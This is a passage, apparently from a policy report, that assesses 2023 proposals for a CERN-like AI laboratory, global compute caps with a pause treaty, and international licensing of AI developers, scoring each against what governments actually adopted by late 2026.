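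The Centre for Future Generations objected that RAISE risked weakening three projects by spreading the Commission's money across them: computing power for academics, an agency to back risky inventions, and a frontier laboratory. It thought a network could not be a CERN for AI, because training a frontier model takes a team working together in one organisation. In *RAISE the bar*, it proposed keeping the network and adding such a team, with its own concentrated computing power.

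Neither critic is neutral, since Hoos and Irgens speak for laboratories that might gain from a large European centre and the think tank was defending its own design. But people with less at stake had similar complaints at the Copenhagen launch. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". Others worried about delay, because projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert, pointed out that many of the Horizon projects then under way had been planned before ChatGPT existed, and that scientists had little freedom to change them.

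The Commission replied that it had never meant to construct a building. Maria Cristina Russo, one of its research directors, said that RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists, so that a biologist in Copenhagen and a climate scientist in Warsaw could both use large-scale AI. She argued that the United States and China were strong in AI but had no dedicated strategy for using it in science. Another official, Liviu Stirbat, said that the EU was preparing for the AI that comes after today's language models, not trying to catch up with them. Several university associations supported the plan and asked for more money.

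This is a reasonable defence of RAISE as a plan for shared computers, since a climate scientist doesn't need to move to Geneva to use a model. But von der Leyen's comparison with CERN had led people to expect a laboratory.

A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic. She was answering only whether Switzerland would take part in the project as it does in CERN, and she said that the initiative was normally for EU countries. That is an important difference from CERN. Britain and Switzerland together pay almost a fifth of CERN's contributions, and a Swiss AI researcher told Swissinfo that they are among Europe's leading countries in AI research. Juijn and colleagues wanted their institute to stay open to like-minded countries outside the EU.

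### Could a joint laboratory speed up a race?

People who proposed a CERN for AI usually expected it to reduce competition between countries, but some versions could increase it. The clearest example is the European laboratory, which would add a competitor with 200,000 advanced chip units and a mission to catch up. Juijn and colleagues partly address this by asking the institute to explore neglected methods rather than copy the American companies, but they also want it to train large general models, partly for the revenue. If a neglected method worked well, the American and Chinese companies would probably adopt it too.

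A safety laboratory could accidentally intensify an AI race. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that visiting researchers might learn how to reproduce a company's model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that companies might do less safety research themselves if an international body did it for them. Both works suggest giving company researchers joint posts at the laboratory and limiting who can join, but having few members would also weaken the laboratory's claim to represent the world.

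Hausenloy and colleagues found a similar problem in their own plan. MAGIC might find a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model. If that method leaked, companies could use it to make their largest models far more capable. They therefore wanted MAGIC to check its research before sharing it, even with member states.

MAGIC's main protection against a race is the ban on large training runs elsewhere. *Taking control* (2023), a policy plan that also recommends MAGIC, relies on a worldwide limit on such runs to let the facility work without rivals. Without the limit, MAGIC would be a large new competitor. If the United States and its allies founded it without China, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to speed up its own work.

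One reply, suggested in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is that rival countries could build trust by raising their investments in turn, each waiting for the other to match its increase before investing more. This works only if both want the project to succeed. Another is a proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI, to limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies might then have less reason to race or to oppose the project. But developers would have to separate the two kinds of ability, which the proposal admits may not be technically possible.

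There is no direct evidence on either side, because no government has built a joint frontier laboratory. CERN's history doesn't help much, since companies weren't competing commercially in particle physics. The danger depends on the plan. Shared computers for academics, at their present size, would hardly affect a race. A well-funded laboratory could do harm if no agreement restrained its rivals. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that the versions that would improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic, and that campaigners should ask for a treaty with verification first.

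### Scores for the four plans

Each cell gives the strict score, then the lenient one. The strict rater compares each plan with only the closest outcome, and the lenient rater also considers related bodies.

| Feature | Shared computers | European laboratory | AI Safety Project | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest outcome | The EU's AI Factories | RAISE | The Alignment Project | None |
| Added by a lenient rater | National programmes | Gigafactories | National AI safety institutes | None |
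| Function | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Powers | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Membership | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Legal form | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Resources | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 6 / 8 | 4 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Verdict | Adopted in part | Replaced by a substitute | Replaced by a substitute | Unadopted |

The AI Factories give academics computing power, but on many separate machines, none comparable to the one LAION wanted. This is why the strict rater gives 1 for function. A lenient rater would call the plan adopted, reasoning that academics care about getting time on a machine, not about where it is. That ignores researchers in countries with no such programme, whom sharing was partly meant to help. The 2023 calls also deserve little credit, because most of this work had already begun.

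The European laboratory gets full marks for membership because the design called for EU countries as members. It gets 0 for function on the strict reading because RAISE has no research team of its own and its main grants had not yet produced any work. That keeps it at "replaced by a substitute" despite a total of 4. The gigafactories could raise the score for resources once the EU signs contracts, but the score for function would rise only if a public institute used them to train models. The design by Juijn and colleagues cannot have inspired von der Leyen's promise, because it was published two months after she made it. She cited CERN itself and none of the 2023 proposals.

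The closest outcome to the proposed safety laboratory is the Alignment Project, a grant fund of about £15 million that Britain's AI safety institute started in July 2025. Its partners include Canada's institute and several companies. It funds the kind of research the laboratory was meant to do, but it has no laboratory and gives researchers no right to see companies' models. A lenient rater would also count the national institutes, which have tested some models before release and signed agreements with one another.

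Governments have built nothing like MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the United States and a few other countries to begin by banning large training runs at home, but no country has done so. The idea still has some supporters. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published several notes on an international project to build AGI, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. He introduced it as unfinished work from research he didn't plan to continue.

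## Global compute caps and a pause treaty

MAGIC could work only if governments banned large training runs everywhere else. Other 2023 proposals called for that ban, or for a temporary halt, without the laboratory. They would have gone further than an inspectorate by stopping companies from building the most powerful systems. No government has accepted such a limit. Lawmakers did adopt computation as a measure. In the EU, a company that uses enough of it to train a model takes on extra duties but may still train the model.

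### What people asked for in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, asked for a public and verifiable six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. It cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and argued that this point had come.

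The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which appeared nine days later, limited the request to models larger than GPT-4. Other AI research could continue, and people could keep using products already on the market.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it, and the total later passed 31,000. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company in July.

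An inspector also could not have determined whether a given training run broke the requested pause, because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no unit of measurement and OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. A week after the letter appeared, he called in *Time* for a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exception for governments or armies. The limit would fall as training methods improved. He also wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

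By October campaigners were calling for a treaty to set the ceiling. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* called for international thresholds on training computation and a procedure for lowering them. It also called for a joint safety laboratory, access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance. That month *Taking control* recommended a cap, MAGIC and compulsory safety evaluations. Miotti's draft treaty followed on 1 November, the opening day of the Bletchley summit.

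A compute cap gives inspectors something to measure, which the pause letter did not. The letter did suggest how long the pause should last, but proposals for caps mostly left open when governments should lift them.

### How a cap would work

A compute cap needs a threshold, a declaration of chips, monitoring of data centres and a response to breaches. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement with figures for each, which they describe as best guesses.

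1. **Threshold.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10^23.
2. **Declaration.** Each country has 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities and register the chips. "Large" means more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
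3. **Monitoring.** Inspectors watch the sites in person and with cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the declarations were true. They can also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a slowly connected cluster can serve customers but cannot easily train. Operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.
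4. **Breach.** A government that another member suspects has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours. Penalties start with closer monitoring and go on to loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the data centre.

The weakest point is the inspection of suspected sites, which needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council. The council would start with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

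### The arithmetic of a cap

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, the share of their theoretical speed that they actually achieve:

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. At 35 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28.6 million seconds, or 331 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 33 days.

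| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.7 years | 566 years |
| 100 | 331 days | 91 years |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 3.3 days | 331 days |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 33 days |

A lower cap is harder to enforce because fewer chips are needed to break it. Breaking a cap of 10^26 within a year takes about 9,000 chips, while 100 would be enough for a cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They still set the declaration threshold at 16 chips, because a prohibited run on so few would take years. They went no lower partly because smaller groups would be even harder to find.

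They estimate two years for 16 chips rather than 5.7, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which H100s perform about twice as fast. Inspectors would have to plan for the fastest plausible run, and a treaty has to specify how to count low-precision operations, as theirs does.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if the cap stayed at 10^26 operations, after one year it would allow models as capable as those that take 3 × 10^26 to train today, and after five years, 243 × 10^26.

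To keep AI ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and about 4 × 10^23 after five. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, so a limit of 16 chips would fall to one chip in about two and a half years. After that, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

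Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A strict cap would probably slow progress, though, because researchers use large training runs to find out which new methods work.

Yudkowsky and the October letter dealt with this by asking for a threshold that falls over time. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep a cap meaningful for decades.

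### What became law

President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It also covered clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips in the table. The order partly met the pause letter's request that governments track large pools of computing power, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

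The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's wider risks and report serious incidents. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips would reach this threshold in 33 days.

Neither law set a limit. Europe has also discussed raising its threshold, whereas campaigners wanted it lowered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites experts who recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. The computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to concentrate on the few most powerful. A cap, by contrast, has to come down because it is meant to hold ability constant.

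Both laws relied on companies' self-reported figures, which no government has an independent technical means of checking. Companies can also legally avoid the thresholds, for example by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller one that stays below them. This loophole matters less for a reporting rule than it would for a ban.

### The 2025 agreement and the question of exit

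Support for a binding limit continued mainly among researchers and campaigners. In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommended a conditional treaty that was closer to licensing than to a cap. Projects above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause those with unacceptable risks.

In September 2025, more than 200 leaders, Nobel laureates and experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Tens of thousands of people signed a late 2025 statement that went further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

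Scher and colleagues wrote their fifteen articles to show what such a prohibition would involve. They put the United States and China in charge because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other countries would join partly because members could buy AI chips and non-members generally could not.

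Many existing models were trained with more computation than the limit of 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that amount. People could keep using such models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because its limits on warships required navies to scrap ships they already had.

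Restricting research would be the most intrusive part of the agreement. Its technical staff would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, so the staff could monitor the leading experts but not everyone who might have a good idea.

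The draft suggests six stages:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. They bring the agreement into force, with the other members.
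5. The world works on making superintelligence safe, including the social and economic problems it would cause.
6. Countries build it under joint supervision.

Scher and colleagues present these stages as a hypothetical path, without dates. The first two would be useful even without the rest, but they would not limit training.

The agreement would last indefinitely. The proposal suggests that governments could lift the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success over several years, but it leaves the details open. A country that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

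*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on this gap. It reviews earlier arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and finds that none sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied country can withdraw.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. This is because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and members would need to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

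These terms would be easier for governments to accept than an indefinite ban, but they are weaker. Extending the limit requires agreement, so a deadlock after five years would probably end it. Finke admits that companies expecting this could spend the last years preparing to expand. By then, better algorithms would also let companies build more capable models under the same cap.

He also considered relaxing the cap only if there had been no AI accidents. This condition would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident. A good safety record with restricted systems would also be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

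### What inspectors can check now

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, including methods that people can already use and ideas that nobody has built.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough detection from power use, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Estimating a chip's location from signal delays, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
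| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters for a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments sign electronically |

The checks that would help a treaty most are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop a reliable on-chip counter of operations, and that enough of the new chips would be in use only after another four years. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its software.

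Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one test it was 95 per cent accurate, but the operators were not trying to hide anything, and no systematic test has shown how well it works when they are.

In late 2026, verifying a cap would depend mostly on inspectors inside data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this and want inspectors to have continuous physical access until the chips can report reliably on themselves. Inspectors could probably verify a cap at large declared sites, but not with the same assurance at small hidden clusters, which matter most when the cap is low.

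Ansari argues that future chips need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive. The larger danger is a back door inserted at the factory. Governments can impose chips with counters only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so the counters may arrive too late if China or others build a separate supply first.

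### The case against a cap

Many critics argue that computation is a poor measure of danger. Small models can cause harm, and developers can improve a model after its main training or let it use more computation on each answer. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. For DeepSeek-R1, 1 per cent is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The 2025 draft would allow fine-tuning of that size with approval, and a smaller adjustment could need no approval.

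Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is a good reason to use computation as a warning sign, but a weaker reason to think that a cap on training would be enough. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so they could concentrate on training. Once models can do a lot of that research, governments would also have to control how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

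The second objection is that a cap would be hard to enforce. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory hide a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP by splitting it into 58 parts. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are far from the frontier, so distributed training does not yet defeat a cap. But if it keeps improving, training will no longer require the large, power-hungry buildings that make it visible to inspectors.

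The draft's threat of force is also hard to believe when aimed at the countries that matter most. Members would promise not to retaliate when others bomb an illegal data centre, but a nuclear power would be unlikely to keep that promise. The threat might deter a small country, but between the United States and China the agreement would have to rely on each government's fear of superintelligence and of starting a new race.

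Opponents also point to lost benefits, such as better medicines and higher productivity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, along with the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that governments misuse their new powers. Their draft lets people keep using existing models and allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. They also argue that an unrestricted race could concentrate far more power in the hands of one company or government.

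People disagree about the benefits mostly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who accepts that estimate can reasonably give up years of progress to reduce the risk, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible would be giving it up for nothing. A survey of opinions cannot establish which of them is right.

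Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, and laboratories and their staff made more calls for a slowdown that year.

### The score

The table scores the pause letter and the compute cap separately, with the strict score before the lenient one in each cell. The EU's threshold is the closest outcome to the cap. Nothing comparable to the pause followed within the letter's proposed six months.

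| Feature | Pause letter | Compute cap | Reasons for the cap's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | The AI Act sets a threshold, the first step of a cap, but allows training above it. |
| Powers | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | The European Commission can demand information and fine companies, but developers don't need its permission for a training run. |
| Membership | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | The law does not bind the United States or China. A lenient rater counts their companies that sell models in the EU. |
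| Legal form | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | EU law binds at least as firmly as a treaty. |
| Resources | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | The Commission has an AI Office with its own staff, but no inspectorate for chips. |
| Total | 0 / 0 | 4 / 6 | |
| Verdict | Unadopted | Replaced by a substitute | |

The compute cap has a strict total of 4, but the rule about function keeps it from counting as partially adopted. Under the lenient score, it would be "adopted in part". The strict verdict is fairer because a cap is meant to prevent certain training runs, and the AI Act prevents none of them.

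The 2023 calls may have influenced the EU threshold, which negotiators set at 10^25 in December 2023, after both open letters. But the EU had been working on the Act since 2021, and its text cites neither letter.

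## International licensing and certification

Licensing would let a developer carry out a large training run after meeting a regulator's conditions, and the regulator could withdraw permission if the developer later broke them. A compute cap would forbid the run however careful the developer was. In 2023 people proposed both national and worldwide licensing. As of December 2026, no international body licensed AI developers or certified the countries that regulate them. Most governments that acted had chosen disclosure and audits instead.

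### How a licence would work

The best-known request came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, and asked policymakers to consider how to apply licensing worldwide. When he spoke at the hearing on 16 May, he said "licensing and testing requirements" (The Washington Times, 2023). Licensing is stricter than registration because a company must wait for approval instead of only telling the government what it is doing. Altman chose licensing when a senator asked what he would do first. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he proposed an agency that would license any project above a certain scale and could "take that license away".

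Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the country needed licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a licensing framework. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approval rules, says the framework would license only companies that managed risks, tested models before release and reported incidents. Congress did not enact it.

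Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, explained in July how licences might fit into a wider system. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They described regulators who set standards, collect information from developers and punish those who break the rules. Fines come after the damage, so they considered two kinds of licence that would come before it:

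- A deployment licence would work like drug approval. The developer would have to show that a model meets safety standards before releasing it widely.
- A development licence would come before training. The developer would have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each new run. American law has a few similar rules, for example for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens.

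The case for a development licence is that a model can do harm before release, because thieves may copy it or the company may use it internally for months. But Anderljung and colleagues thought only the riskiest models justified a licence, and licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too much. Like the inspectorate OpenAI proposed, the licence would probably not have covered any model then on the market.

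### The agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed

Gary Marcus, who had earlier called for a CERN for AI, testified beside Altman. A few weeks before, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, his article with Reuel in *The Economist*, had argued for an agency to deal with risks such as cybercrime, misinformation and new toxins. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* quotes their description of the agency as "global, neutral, non-profit". They wanted governments and large technology companies to support it, and mentioned the civil aviation organisation as a mild model because it advises states. Marcus later wrote that Altman told him before the hearing that he liked the idea, and then told the senators so.

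An international AI agency could advise, inspect or license. The most developed international design, "International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach", was published in August 2023 by the Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel and eleven co-authors. It proposed an organization that would certify states' oversight of AI rather than license companies directly.

### Certifying countries

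Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, which would license their own companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check that each country had put them into law and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The system would not cover military AI.

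The authors sketched three licences that a certified country might have to require.

| Licence for | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP of training | Describe the training, data and hardware in advance; evaluate the risks; prevent copying |
| A company that trains such models | Not specified | Show good security and a record of following the rules |
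| A large data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Account for every chip; refuse unlicensed developers; report customers who train frontier models |

Consider an invented country, Arland, whose companies export AI software.

1. **Licence.** A company in Arland applies to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 4,000 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for compute caps, the run would take about 41 days. Arland's regulator approves it.
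2. **Audit.** Auditors from the international organisation visit the regulator, not the company. Arland's law meets the standard, but the regulator relied on the company's paperwork and never checked that the run took place on the declared chips.
3. **Help.** The organisation sends experts to train the regulator's staff. The civil aviation organisation did something similar for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. Trager and colleagues set no deadline for corrections, so suppose Arland has six months.
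4. **Loss of certification.** Arland changes nothing, and the organisation withdraws its certificate.
5. **Trade penalty.** Other certified countries stop importing Arland's AI products, along with foreign products built on them. If they have also linked chip exports to certification, chip makers stop deliveries.
6. **Return.** Arland's regulator starts checking hardware and passes a new audit, and trade resumes.

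The fifth step would need no new vote if the organisation certified only countries that had already written the trade ban into their laws. Governments often avoid punishing a treaty partner because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, they would have to act to stop the punishment. The paper acknowledges that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one major market left, others could follow.

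The regulator's failure would hurt every AI company in Arland, including those that had followed the rules. This is unfair to them, but it would give them a reason to demand a competent regulator.

### Why trade would replace inspection

The design copies three organisations that have little power to impose penalties themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which deals with financial crime, review countries' rules and publish the results. If American officials find that a country falls short of the aviation standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. FATF lists countries with weak controls. The International Maritime Organization audits how countries regulate shipping, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that do badly.

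Trager and colleagues cite good results from international standards in finance and aviation. The share of countries meeting FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Neither figure proves much about certification. They acknowledge that money laundering is hard to measure, and aircraft and navigation improved enormously over those 75 years.

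"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" proposes that governments check their own companies, instead of an international inspectorate, mainly because of secrecy. It mentions a belief that some governments used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. Under the proposed arrangement, fewer foreigners would see a company's valuable information.

Some secrets could still leak through the standards. Setting a sensible computing threshold, for example, requires knowing how efficient the newest training methods are. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without explaining it, but concede that other governments would find the recommendation less convincing. The arrangement also requires trust in national regulators, who may want their own countries' companies to win.

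Smaller countries could avoid the cost of building their own agency by asking the organisation to monitor companies for them. Other proposals still called for an international body to judge products itself. In April 2024, Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* called for a UN agency with a role in approving AI products for sale.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to start setting up the organisation at a summit and agree on its structure within six months. They noted that 52 governments negotiated the civil aviation organisation's founding treaty in little more than a month in 1944. The governments at Bletchley did not begin such talks, although President Macron of France suggested in 2026 that market access should depend on safety principles.

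### What governments adopted instead

The EU and three American states passed laws with some of the same conditions but without the permission.

| Law | What companies must do | Closest feature to a licence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models; report serious incidents | The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model after release |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | A published safety framework |
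| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Compulsory registration |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Similar duties to California's | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |

New York's law comes close to registration, the weaker option in Altman's phrase "licensing or registration". It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue, while a company that lost a licence could lose its whole market.

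Audits also differ from licences because they can happen after a model is released. The Illinois auditor will assess a company's compliance once a year, so a model could reach millions of people before anyone outside the company reviews its release. The Commission can remove a model from the EU market, much as a regulator can withdraw a licence, but only after finding a problem. For certain high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, the EU's AI Act will require a check before sale, which companies will usually do themselves.

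California passed further audit and disclosure laws in September 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November the state was still only proposing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for laboratories. A shutdown power would let California stop a dangerous model, but developers would still not need approval beforehand.

Federal rules were mostly voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists proposals in Congress for audits, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, none of which had become law. A draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how far the debate had moved from licensing. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term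 risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would therefore put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licence would require the company to show that its model was safe.

China came closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. Officials mainly check the chatbots' answers for forbidden content, especially political content. They published a draft of the rules a month before Altman testified, so his testimony did not prompt them.

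### Objections and replies

Critics suspected that licences would protect the companies asking for them, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a start-up. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies for small developers and rules that apply only to the riskiest models. Whether such rules spare small developers depends on the threshold. Trager and colleagues used 10^24 FLOP as an example, which would now cover many modest companies, because a thousand chips, costing about $30 million in 2025, can exceed it in about 33 days. New York's revenue test avoids this problem, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

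Open models are harder to regulate because once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can cancel the licence but cannot retrieve the copies. A development licence helps because the regulator can intervene before publication. Matheny wanted to go further by stopping companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. This would hurt academics and small companies that rely on free models. It also works only in participating countries, because a ban on imported products does little to stop people downloading a file from an uncertified country. This seems to be the strongest objection to Trager and colleagues' design.

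The design might also break trade law, which generally forbids countries from discriminating between trading partners. Trager and colleagues think it would be legal, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow measures that protect life or essential security and favour restrictions based on international standards. A ban might still have to pass a "necessity test", in which judges consider how important the aim is, how much the ban helps, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. Their legal argument is plausible but untested. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that lost its certificate unfairly might have nowhere to appeal.

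Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected to the agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed, arguing that a powerful government could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. Certifying countries avoids a single world regulator but does not remove this concern, because the data centre licence would require operators to report customers who use frontier models for high-risk purposes.

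### The score

The table lists the national licence and the certification of countries separately, and gives the strict score before the lenient one. Altman addressed the US government, so the raters compare the licence with American state laws. The strict rater counts only California's SB 53, which was already in force.

| Feature | National licence | Certification of countries | Reasons for the licence's score |
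|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | Developers need no permission. A lenient rater counts New York's registration. |
| Powers | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | States can demand incident reports and fine companies, but cannot refuse a release. |
| Membership | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | California is home to several leading companies, but there is no federal law. |
| Legal form | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | State laws are binding. |
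| Resources | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | New York has a new oversight office and a $55 million research centre, but its law starts in 2027. |
| Total | 4 / 6 | 0 / 0 | |
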